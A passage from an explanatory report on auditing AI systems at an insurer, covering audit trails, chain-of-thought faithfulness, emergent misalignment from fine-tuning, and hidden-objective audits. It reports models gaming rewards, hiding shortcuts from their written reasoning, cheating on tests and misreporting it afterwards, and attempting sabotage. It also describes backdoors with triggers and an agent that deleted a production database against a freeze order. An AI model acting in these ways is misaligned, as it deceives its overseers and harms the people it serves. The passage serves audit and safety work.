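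Suppliers may also refuse to share trade secrets, and Ojewale and colleagues suggest signed pointers for such cases. The model maker gives the vendor a digitally signed reference to a record in its own log, and a few harmless details, such as the model version and a hash. The insurer's auditor can later check that the record still matches without seeing the rest of the log. This can confirm, for example, that a test report existed in January and has not changed since. Judging whether the test was any good still requires reading the report, so the contract should let an independent examiner do that in confidence.

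### Personal data, storage and unread logs

An insurance claim may contain a home address, bank details and photographs of someone's bedroom. The GDPR generally requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and delete it when they no longer need it. A hash chain makes deletion awkward because removing a record breaks the chain.

The usual remedy is to keep the personal data outside the chain. The insurer stores the claim in an encrypted file, and the chain contains only a reference to the file and its hash. When the retention period ends, the insurer deletes the file, and the chain still verifies. The hash needs protection too, since anyone who suspects that a record concerns a particular person could hash that person's name and date of birth and look for a match. Adding a secret random value to the data before hashing prevents this, as long as the insurer keeps the value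 secret and deletes it along with the file.

After deletion, an auditor can confirm that a record existed on a certain date but cannot reconstruct the decision. The library from Ojewale and colleagues logs hashes of requests and answers, with only an optional short preview of the text. An insurer that used it without storing the full text separately would have the same problem from the start. The insurer has to choose a retention period that allows for complaints and lawsuits, and be able to justify it to a privacy regulator.

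Text takes up little storage. If the insurer handles 1,000 claims a day, with 60 kilobytes of text for each, it will produce about 22 gigabytes a year, which fits on a memory stick. Ten photographs per claim, at 3 megabytes each, would add about 11 terabytes, but the insurer already keeps these in its claims system, so the audit trail needs only their hashes and locations. The insurer can also store each version of a policy once and refer to it, rather than copying the same clause into thousands of records. Agents that take hundreds of steps, or services with millions of users, produce far more text.

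Getting people to read the records is harder. Ojewale and colleagues expect long-running systems to produce millions of records, and call for tools that summarise them and flag anomalies or policy breaches. At the insurer, software might send an alert when a template goes live without approval, when refusals rise by more than three percentage points in a week, or when a model version changes without notice. A named employee should have to respond to each alert, and the response should become part of the trail.

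Software can also compare handlers. If one accepted all 412 recommendations in a month, typically within nine seconds of opening the claim, she almost certainly wasn't reading the documents, though the recommendations may still have been right. The insurer could check its handlers as the vial factory could check its inspectors, by planting a few wrong recommendations and stopping any resulting payments before they leave the bank. Such monitoring can easily become intrusive, and Ojewale and colleagues warn that audit logs should not legitimise surveillance of workers. It would be fairer to tell handlers about the checks in advance and ask whether they have enough time for each claim before blaming them for rushing.

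A person should also read a random sample of complete trails, perhaps 30 a month, because alerts catch only problems that someone anticipated. An employee who tries to reconstruct an ordinary claim will soon notice if the retrieved passages are missing, which is much better than finding out after a customer has sued.

### What a fixed form removes

The insurer could reduce the assistant's output freedom by replacing its written recommendation with a short form. The model would choose "pay", "refuse" or "refer to a specialist", enter an amount, and select a policy clause from a list. The software would reject anything else. This changes the trail less than it might seem to:

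| Part of the trail | With free text | With the fixed form |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and photographs | Needed | Needed |
| Retrieved passages | Needed | Needed |
| Prompt and template version | Needed | Needed, plus the version of the form |
| Model version and settings | Needed | Needed |
| Output | Several paragraphs | One choice, an amount and a clause number |
| Checks for abusive or invented wording | Needed | Replaced by a check that the form is valid |
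| Handler's edits to the wording | Needed | Gone |
| Handler's decision and reason | Needed | Needed |
| Approval of changes | Needed | Needed |

The form eliminates only the fields about wording. If the written recommendation took up 3 of the 60 kilobytes of text per claim, the form would reduce storage by about 5%. The model still reads the same documents, so an outdated policy can cause errors just as easily. The same three companies can also still make changes without telling one another.

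The form barely shortens the audit trail, but it makes the records much easier to evaluate. The insurer can count how often handlers overruled a "refuse" recommendation, compare the recommended amounts with what loss adjusters later found, and see whether the assistant began choosing one clause more often after a template change. With free text, someone would first have to read and interpret each recommendation.

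To shorten the trail much further, the insurer would have to restrict what goes into the model. If handlers entered ten facts from a fixed list and the assistant searched no documents, the trail would contain no retrieved passages and the prompt would be only a few lines long. But the assistant would miss anything the list left out, such as a note from the plumber that the pipe had burst the night before.

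The fixed form also gives the handler no written reason for the recommendation. Many language models can write out their reasoning before they fill in a form. An insurer could store that text as well, but the insurer would need to know how far to trust it.

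## Written reasoning as audit evidence

When a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers, companies often store this text as the record of why the system made its decision. Suppose the insurer's assistant is assessing a claim for a stained ceiling. It writes that the plumber found a corroded joint, so the leak was gradual, and that the policy excludes gradual leaks. It then recommends refusing the claim. This text looks like a claims handler's note and may accurately describe how the model reached its answer, but nothing in the way models produce such text guarantees that it does.

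### Working notes and justifications

Researchers call this text a chain of thought. The model generates it in the same way as the answer, so each token becomes part of the input for the next. A model can do only a limited number of sequential calculation steps per token, so for a longer calculation it has to write down intermediate results and use them as input. Asked for 37 × 48, it might write that 37 × 40 is 1,480 and that 37 × 8 is 296, then add them to get 1,776. If a researcher changes 296 to 396 before the model adds the two numbers, and the answer becomes 1,876, the model was using the written number to calculate its answer.

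In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) describe a model's written reasoning as working memory. They argue that in the design used by nearly all leading models, any long enough series of reasoning steps has to pass through this text.

Unlike a Shapley value, written reasoning does not come from a separate calculation on the model's scores. It is faithful if it reports the factors that actually led to the answer. The model's internal calculations may already favour "refuse" before it writes a word, and the reasoning that follows may only justify that answer. Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct final answers, which does little to encourage the model to list every factor that influenced it.

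### The hint experiment of 2025

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic tested faithfulness by giving models the same multiple-choice questions twice, once plain and once with a hint that pointed to one of the options. Some hints were remarks that a Stanford professor favoured that option, and others were messages giving the answer as if someone had obtained it through unauthorised access to a system.

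If a model answered B without a hint but C with a hint pointing to C, the researchers inferred that the hint had probably caused the change. They then checked whether the written reasoning mentioned relying on the hint.

Some models would have switched answers even without the hint, because their answers vary between runs, so the researchers corrected for chance. Suppose that on 1,000 questions with four options, a model switches to the hinted option 200 times and to the other two options 40 times, 20 times to each. About 20 of the 200 switches to the hinted option were probably due to chance and the other 180 to the hint. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 45 cases, the corrected rate of mentioning it is 45 out of 180, or 25%.

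That was the average result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's own model. DeepSeek's R1 mentioned the hints it used 39% of the time. For the hints about unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so an auditor should not assume that a long, careful explanation is complete.

Both models are several generations old, and the test was a hard one for written reasoning because a model needs no working memory to copy an answer from a hint. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about today's models, but an auditor can still use the method on any system she can rerun with a changed input.

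### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Google described a more recent case in October 2026, when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model. The case concerns reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task. For example, a model asked to write a program might write one that only prints the answers the automatic tests expect. In one training run, a penalty meant for shortcuts in the model's solutions was accidentally applied to its written reasoning too.

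Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in the forum series *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes the run as small and "not part of any production model". The figures therefore do not describe Argon itself. During training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall in hacking-related terms.

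A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer writing about it. Training strengthens whatever behavior raises the score, and here it evidently strengthened the second. This could have happened without any intention to deceive.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in a batch of tasks at the start, and that this number rose by 26%, in line with the features of its solutions:

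| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

While the number of unmentioned shortcuts quadrupled, an auditor who counted the shortcuts mentioned in the text would have seen a fall of 10%. If she had searched for suspicious words instead, she might have seen a fall of 61% and concluded that the system had improved.

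She therefore can't treat cleaner written reasoning after an update as evidence that the model has improved. She needs to examine the outputs and ask the vendor whether any reward or penalty in training depended on the reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. An insurer with good intentions could make the same mistake. If it trained its assistant to stop writing about customers' nationality, the assistant might stop mentioning nationality but still be influenced by it.

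### What testers found in 2026

Written reasoning can also be incomplete without such an accident. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in July 2026 on models that broke the rules of its cybersecurity tests. Each model had to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system, using only permitted methods. Another language model read the full record of each attempt and flagged out-of-scope or forbidden actions. AISI calls these actions cheating, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone.

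Every model in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* tried to cheat at least some of the time, and the models often did not discuss it in their reasoning. When the testers asked afterwards, the models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the specific action that broke the rules, because it adjusts how much it writes at each step. AISI had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this analysis because it did not have full access to their reasoning. A company that rents a model may have the same problem, and should find out whether its log contains the full reasoning or only a summary.

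A model's stated reason can also be a bad one. During another AISI test in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project run by real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. An auditor would have to check the model's stated reason against the facts to see that it was wrong.

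In December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. One of these properties is models' need to write out their working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The limit for earlier models was problems that would take about six minutes.

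*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider set of tasks and estimated the time horizon at roughly 15 to 40 minutes, with an uncertainty range of eight minutes to an hour. Using data up to April 2026, the same project had forecast that models would not reach 30 minutes until the end of the decade.

A handler may well decide a simple claim in less than 40 minutes. The comparison is loose because claims are not mathematics problems, but a model of this kind might not need written reasoning to decide a simple claim. Any reasoning it did write would then be less likely to contain the steps that produced the decision.

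Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and gave no figure for how often models do it in ordinary use. Cheng points out that an older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had more control over its reasoning than any current one, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test did not exist yet.

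### Why the text is still worth keeping

At the end of Google's training run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. OpenAI built 13 evaluations to measure how well a monitor can detect a model's behaviour, and found that monitors did better when models wrote longer reasoning. Reading the reasoning also worked better than looking at actions alone. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that companies now commonly monitor one AI model by having another review both its actions and its text.

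OpenAI's experience also shows how quickly the value of this evidence can change. Before GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. Its documentation for Astra describes shorter reasoning that often omits or weakens the evidence a monitor needs, according to the technology news site The Stack. Korbak, who works at OpenAI, told followers that monitoring the text "has no good substitute now". A buyer should therefore ask for monitorability results for the exact version it will use. Developers have measured monitorability, and under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models they send their reports to the EU's AI Office, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

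For an insurer, written reasoning may be most useful for finding ordinary mistakes. Suppose a homeowner's policy began on 05/03/2026, meaning March 5, and a pipe burst in April. The assistant recommends refusing the claim, and its reasoning gives the start date as May 3, after the leak. A handler can spot the misread date in seconds. If she had seen only the recommendation, she might have spent half an hour looking for the problem, or accepted the refusal.

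A mention of an improper factor in the written reasoning is therefore a good reason to investigate, but the absence of one is weaker evidence that nothing went wrong. Suppose an improper factor influences 100 of every 1,000 recommendations, and the reasoning never mentions such a factor when it played no part. If the reasoning mentions the factor in 64% of the affected cases, 36 affected cases remain among the 936 recommendations without a mention, or about 4%. If it does so in only 25%, as in the Claude experiment, 75 remain among 975, or about 8%, which is only slightly below the 10% the auditor would expect without reading the reasoning.

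### Checking without trusting the model

The insurer can design the assistant so that the important parts of a recommendation don't rest on the assistant's own account. For example, if the assistant writes that it searched the customer's claims history and found two earlier leaks, an auditor can check the database's log to see whether the search took place and what it returned, and can repeat the search on a saved copy of the data.

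Arithmetic is even easier to check, since anyone can redo the sum behind a recommended payment, though the insurer would do better to have ordinary software calculate it. The auditor can check a quotation from the plumber's report by looking for it in the report. None of these checks requires the auditor to know what happened inside the model.

Some statements can't be verified just by identifying their source. If the assistant writes that a stain looks several months old, it can cite the photograph it relied on, but someone who knows about water damage still has to examine the photograph. Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that monitoring can fail when reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. The insurer should therefore try to have as few decisions as possible where the assistant's reasoning is the main evidence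 of a problem.

### A refusal that cites a clause

Suppose the insurer requires the assistant to support every refusal by quoting a policy clause and a passage from the claim file. Software compares both quotations with the originals and rejects any that don't match. It accepts the two quotations the assistant gives for refusing the stained ceiling claim: clause 7.3, which excludes damage from water that has been leaking for 14 days or more, and the plumber's remark that the joint was "heavily corroded".

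| Question | Where the auditor looks | Does the citation settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Was the clause in force on the day of the claim? | Dated copy of the customer's policy | Yes, if the software checked that copy |
| Did the plumber write those words? | Plumber's report | Yes |
| Had the pipe been leaking for 14 days? | Plumber, photographs, loss adjuster | No |
| Does another clause restore the cover? | The rest of the policy | No |
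| Did clause 7.3 lead the model to recommend refusal? | Repeat runs with altered inputs | No |

The citation shows that the assistant did not invent the clause, and it gives the homeowner something specific to dispute. She might reply that a joint can corrode for years before it leaks. She might also find clause 7.6, which covers leaks hidden inside a wall that the customer could not have noticed. The assistant quoted the exclusion accurately but left out this exception. The insurer could reduce this risk by linking each exclusion to its exceptions and having the software show the handler both.

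The auditor can adapt Anthropic's hint experiment to find out what led to the recommendation. She runs the original claim 20 times and gets 18 refusals. She then deletes a note that the customer has made two earlier claims, and gets only 5 refusals. When she restores the note and deletes clause 7.3 instead, she gets 16 refusals, most of them citing another clause. The note appears to have mattered far more than the clause, although the reasoning never mentioned the note. Deleting a clause makes the file unusual, so she should try the same changes on other claims before drawing a firm conclusion.

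The refusal may still be correct. If the pipe had been leaking for a month and no exception applied, the policy excludes the damage whatever influenced the model. A court deciding only whether the insurer owes the money might not care about the note, but a regulator looking into unfair treatment would. The assistant might find a valid exclusion whenever a customer has claimed before and overlook the same exclusion for everyone else. Each citation would pass the software's check, and the auditor would discover the pattern only by comparing customers with similar leaks.

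## How fine-tuning for one task can change the whole model

Fine-tuning a language model for one task does little to narrow the range of tasks it can handle, and experiments since 2025 show that it can change the model's behaviour on subjects that the new training never touched. Vendors nevertheless often sell fine-tuned models as specialists. Suppose a vendor trains a general model further on 40,000 of an insurer's past home claims and sells the result as a claims model. If the insurer's auditors test only how well it assesses claims, as they might with a credit scorecard, they could miss changes in how it behaves on other subjects.

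### Why the breadth remains

Many companies fine-tune with a cheap method called LoRA, which freezes the general model's weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Each adapted table of weights, *W*, becomes

W′ = W + BA

where *B* is tall and thin, and *A* is short and wide. If *W* has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it contains 64 million weights. If *B* is 8,000 by 64 and *A* is 64 by 8,000, the adapter has about 1 million, or 1.6% as many. Removing the adapter brings back the general model exactly as it was.

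Fine-tuning scores the model only on the examples it receives. Training on 40,000 claims does not penalise the model for being able to write a poem or a computer virus, so it usually keeps such abilities, though they may get worse. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) cites earlier research showing that fine-tuning mostly adjusts existing capabilities and leaves the weights very close to the originals.

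A small change to the weights can still have wide effects because the adapter applies to every input, not only to claims. A question about history passes through the same altered weights as a report of a burst pipe.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a drastic side effect of this kind, and *Nature* published the work in January 2026. Their training set had 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Evans, one of the researchers, explains in the talk *Emergent Misalignment* that the user came across as a novice and that the answer did not mention the flaw. Someone who trusted the assistant might have used the code.

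The researchers fine-tuned several models on this data and then asked eight neutral questions unrelated to code. Asked for three thoughts about humans and AIs, one tuned model answered that AIs were superior and should enslave humans. Other answers praised the Nazis or gave dangerous advice without a warning. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gave harmful answers about 20% of the time after the training and essentially never before it. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

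Researchers call a model misaligned when its behaviour conflicts with what its developers intended. They call this effect emergent misalignment, because the training examples showed only bad code and the rest emerged by itself. To find the cause, Betley and colleagues also trained models on other data:

| Training data | Harmful answers to the neutral questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with the flaw not disclosed | Some of the time |
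| Secure code | Almost none |
| Insecure code that the user had asked for, with a reason | Almost none |
| Examples of complying with harmful requests | Almost none |

The secure-code model shows that training on code was not the cause. When the user asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a security class, the answers also contained flaws but deceived nobody, so harm to an unsuspecting user seems to have mattered more than the flaws. The model trained to comply with harmful requests was jailbroken, meaning it no longer refused them. The insecure-code model still refused most such requests, so a tester who checked only for refusals could have passed it.

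Evans offers a tentative explanation. A malicious assistant is more likely than a well-meaning one to write undisclosed security flaws, so each example pushes the model slightly towards malice in general. The model could fit the examples by being malicious only when writing code, but none of them pushes it to behave well elsewhere. Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that a model can learn this narrow version with an added training penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. The general version fitted the training data better and survived small disturbances better, which helps explain why ordinary training produces it.

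### What a test of the intended task would miss

Suppose a software company had bought the tuned GPT-4o as a coding assistant and tested it on 10,000 programming tasks. If the company had only checked that each program ran, it might have found few problems. A security review would have found the flaws in the code, which are reason enough to reject the model, but it would not have found the model's opinions about enslaving humans. Another 90,000 programming tasks would not have revealed those opinions either, because the company would still not have asked the model for its views on humans.

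A test on unrelated subjects can also miss harmful behavior if it collects too few answers. If a model gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, there is a 17% chance (0.8⁸) that eight questions, each asked once, will produce no harmful answers. If the rate is one in a thousand, the auditor needs about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Even 3,000 answers may not reveal the behaviour if it depends on a trigger. Betley and colleagues trained another version to write insecure code only when the request contained a particular signal, and it gave harmful answers to other questions only when they contained that signal too. Most examples in such a training set could be good, so the problem would be harder to find by reading a sample.

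Models also gave harmful answers more often when the researchers formatted a neutral question like one of the coding tasks from training. An auditor of the claims model should therefore ask each unrelated question twice, once in plain words and once inside text that looks like a claim file.

### Replications and limits

OpenAI researchers soon reproduced and extended this result. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight domains, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. They tested the models on 44 prompts and counted an answer as misaligned only if it was malicious, illegal or unethical. Every set of bad advice caused broad misalignment. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and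 counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than obviously absurd advice, and subtle errors are the ones a company is likely to overlook in its own data.

The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and a grader rewards some of them. This matters to a company that trains an assistant on a score, such as the amount saved per claim. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Evans describes an Anthropic model that learned to cheat on coding tasks. When Anthropic let it help with safety research in a real codebase, the model attempted sabotage.

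More recent tests give similar results. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes three models fine-tuned on narrow data, one each for medicine, finance and sports. Each model answered each of 168 prompts from outside its domain eight times. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8% for the medicine model, 34.5% for the finance model and 27.3% for the sports model. These rates are not directly comparable with the 20% for GPT-4o because the questions and grading differed.

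In all of these experiments, the researchers deliberately used bad training examples or rewarded bad answers, so an insurer with ordinary claims data probably runs a smaller risk. Wang and colleagues found that data written by people caused broad misalignment only if the tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. When they mixed correct and incorrect examples, the outcome depended on the proportion. By their measure, fine-tuning the insecure-code model on only 200 harmless examples suppressed the misalignment completely.

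Mixing ordinary data into the training set also suppresses the effect on the standard tests, according to the research digest *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of april 2026* (2026), but the trigger experiment is a reason not to rely entirely on those tests. Screening the training data may not prevent the problem either. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data can pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned.

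### The search for a hidden objective

Auditors rarely know in advance what a side effect will look like. In 2025, Anthropic tested whether people could find one without being told what it was. Its researchers trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model, knowing only that something might be wrong with it.

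Three of the four teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send prompts and read the answers.

The successful teams' methods included searching the training data for documents about the errors and using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that breaks a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, into thousands of features that often correspond to recognisable topics. The teams also used prompting tricks, such as having the model write the user's next message. A model trained to withhold information when it answers as the assistant may be more likely to reveal it when it writes as someone else.

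The exercise doesn't quite show that auditors need the weights, though it is often taken as proof. The fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights, and one team is a very small sample. Making a model write the user's message requires only an interface that permits it, not the weights.

### Black-box and white-box tools on 56 models

Black-box tools did better in a larger experiment. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of an open model with 70 billion weights, giving each version one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Another favoured Russian interests in discussions of policy. Further training made the models much less likely to disclose these behaviours.

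The auditor was an AI agent built on a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most trials it had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

| Extra tool | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text, with a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
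| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote many varied prompts for the agent. Without it, the three black-box techniques in the middle of the table did no better than ordinary chat, mainly because the agent used them badly or not at all. Steering adds a fixed pattern to the model's activations as it writes. The honesty pattern made models report faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on those false reports.

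Other white-box tools helped with some models. The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions of it and had the milder training against confessing. They lowered it on models with the stronger training. On the hardest group, which had learned from examples of the behaviour and then had the stronger training, no tool of either type improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

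Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent sometimes failed to use evidence that a tool had exposed. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave only the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder picked out features about the format of competitive programming problems, a strong clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A better auditor might have followed up the clue, so the low scores for white-box tools may partly reflect a weak agent. All 56 models in the main results also came from one original model, and the researchers had planted each behaviour.

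Black-box methods can also fail. *AuditBench* mentions a separate exercise in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. *How to train your model organism* (2026) offers a possible reason why such audits succeed or fail. Agents looked for biases that researchers had planted in medical models, and found racial bias most often and age bias least often. Black-box success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. Auditors who can only read outputs may therefore find less as models write down less of their reasoning.

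### Comparing a model with its original

One white-box method exploits the fact that a narrowly tuned model has changed in a consistent direction. In the 2025 study of readable traces, Minder and colleagues fed the same 10,000 pieces of random web text to a tuned model and its original. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original's activations from the tuned model's and averaged the differences over all the texts:

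δⱼ = average of [ hⱼ(tuned) − hⱼ(original) ]

Here *hⱼ* is the list of activations at position *j*. In a toy model with three activations, the original might average (0.2, 1.0, −0.5) and the tuned version (0.2, 1.6, −0.5), a difference of (0, 0.6, 0). Since the web text is unrelated to the training, most of this difference is a constant bias that the tuning added.

The researchers then used two methods to translate the difference into words. The first method finds the tokens most closely related to the difference. For a model tuned on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "investments" and "high". The second adds a magnified copy of the difference to the model's activations while it generates text. With this method, the same model began to recommend high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

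An AI agent with these clues and five chances to question both versions identified the general subject of the training for 30 of 33 models, or 91%. An agent without the clues did so for only 39%, even with 50 chances. The clues also helped with identifying details, but the agent that had them scored high on details for only 30% of the models.

This looks like the opposite of the *AuditBench* result, but none of the white-box tools in *AuditBench* compared a tuned model with its original. An auditor who has both models may learn far more than one who has only the tuned model.

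This result is also the best evidence for narrowness, since the traces come from the narrow training itself. When every example concerns the same subject, the model can improve its score by always leaning towards that subject. Broad training of the kind that turns a raw model into a chatbot left little or no trace, and more realistic specialist training left a weaker one. The models had between 1 billion and 32 billion weights, so the result covers fairly capable systems, though not the largest.

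Companies can also remove the traces of fine-tuning unintentionally. Mixing in one unrelated document for every ten training documents reduced the traces considerably, and when there were equal numbers of each, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject of the training. Mixing in ordinary data is also one of the remedies for emergent misalignment, so a vendor that trains its model carefully may leave fewer traces for an auditor to find.

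When a trace survives, it shows the subject of the training. An insurer probably knows that already, so the trace would be more useful as a check on the vendor. If a supposed claims model leaned towards debt collection, the insurer would have good reason to question the vendor about it.

### Models with few connections

Some researchers try to design models to be understandable from the start. A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular behaviour, such as closing a quotation with the right mark. In an ordinary, or dense, model, almost every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and circuits overlap. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained so that most of their weights are zero.

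On a set of simple tasks, the circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than in dense models that predicted text about equally well. If a dense circuit had 3,200 connections, for example, the sparse one would have about 200, few enough to draw on a large sheet of paper. When the researchers switched off the few units in a circuit and left the rest of the network alone, performance on the task fell sharply, so the model was relying on that circuit for the task.

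*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined individual weights. In sparse models, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights had an explanation that held up when tested. This was not true of dense models. The models studied were small research models of code and simple stories, far less capable than a model that could assess an insurance claim.

Interpretability researchers may not have to give up on ordinary models. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), who work for the interpretability company Goodfire, report that single neurons in these models are easier to describe and predict than most of the field had assumed. A short description of one neuron still falls far short of explaining why a model with billions of weights refused a claim.

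Sparse models are easy to follow because they have few connections. Fine-tuning a dense model on insurance claims narrows its purpose but leaves it just as dense, so a buyer cannot expect it to be as easy to follow as a sparse model.

### Interpretability as an audit tool in late 2026

The laboratories that study this most closely have moved away from trying to explain whole models. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team was concentrating on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had previously aimed to understand fully how networks work by breaking them into parts. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year before in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

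Two of Lindsey's reasons also concern auditors. One is that outputs and written reasoning may become less informative. The other is that companies increasingly need to investigate incidents, which often depend on what was happening inside a model when it acted.

The most promising tools turn activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The closer the match, the higher the reward. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases where the model had registered that it was being tested but did not say so. Auditing agents with the tool were also better than those without it at investigating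 a deliberately misaligned model, even without access to that model's training data.

The reward depends only on rebuilding the activation, so the training does not directly require a description to be true. Anthropic's researchers checked their findings with other methods, and an outside auditor should do the same. Anthropic now bases some of its monitors on such tools but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

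Banks and insurers can use interpretability to find possible problems to investigate in a model. No one can yet certify that a model contains nothing harmful, so they should be suspicious of anyone who sells such a certificate.

### What a buyer should ask to see

Much of the useful evidence about a fine-tuned model concerns how it differs from the original, and a vendor may not keep this unless a customer asks. The insurer could request the following before it signs:

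| Request | Use |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the original model, with continued access to it | Compare behaviour before and after tuning |
| Training examples, their sources and any ordinary data mixed in | Look for bad claims decisions, and judge whether traces are likely to survive |
| The goal or score used in any reinforcement learning | See whether training could have rewarded unfair refusals |
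| Results on unrelated subjects, for both versions | Detect side effects outside claims |
| Weights of both versions, for an independent examiner | Compare activations |
| Dates and contents of later rounds of tuning | Decide when to repeat the tests |

If the vendor will not release its training data, an independent examiner could read a sample in confidence. The examiner should look closely at the claims decisions. If the insurer used to underpay elderly customers, the model may learn to do so too, which would be a serious problem even if the model's behavior on other subjects did not change.

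Suppose the vendor runs 400 prompts on subjects unrelated to the tuning task, five times each, on both the original and tuned models. The original gives 2 harmful answers out of 2,000, and the tuned model gives 14. If the 14 are spread over a dozen prompts, the tuning has probably changed the model's behavior. If they all come from three prompts about money, the change may be confined to that subject, and the examiner should write more prompts about money before deciding. An average safety score would not distinguish these two cases.

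An ordinary chat window may not let the examiner write the opening words of the model's answer or have the model continue raw text, so the contract should give her an interface that allows both. If the insurer runs a small tuned model on its own machines, she can probably repeat the tests exactly. The vendor's results are no longer valid once the vendor tunes the model again, even if the new examples are all about roof tiles.

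A small insurer may get none of this from a large vendor, but it can still spend an afternoon asking the claims model about medicine, money and history, both directly and within invented claim files. If the software accepts only a fixed form with no free text, neither the insurer nor its customers can ask such questions.

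## AI agents limited by instructions or by permissions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an AI agent from the coding company Replit. He described what he wanted in plain English, and the agent wrote the code and ran commands. After more than a week, he ordered a freeze. According to LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue*, the standing directive was "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". The agent then ran a command that wiped the app's production database, which held live data. By SaaStr's account, the database contained 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

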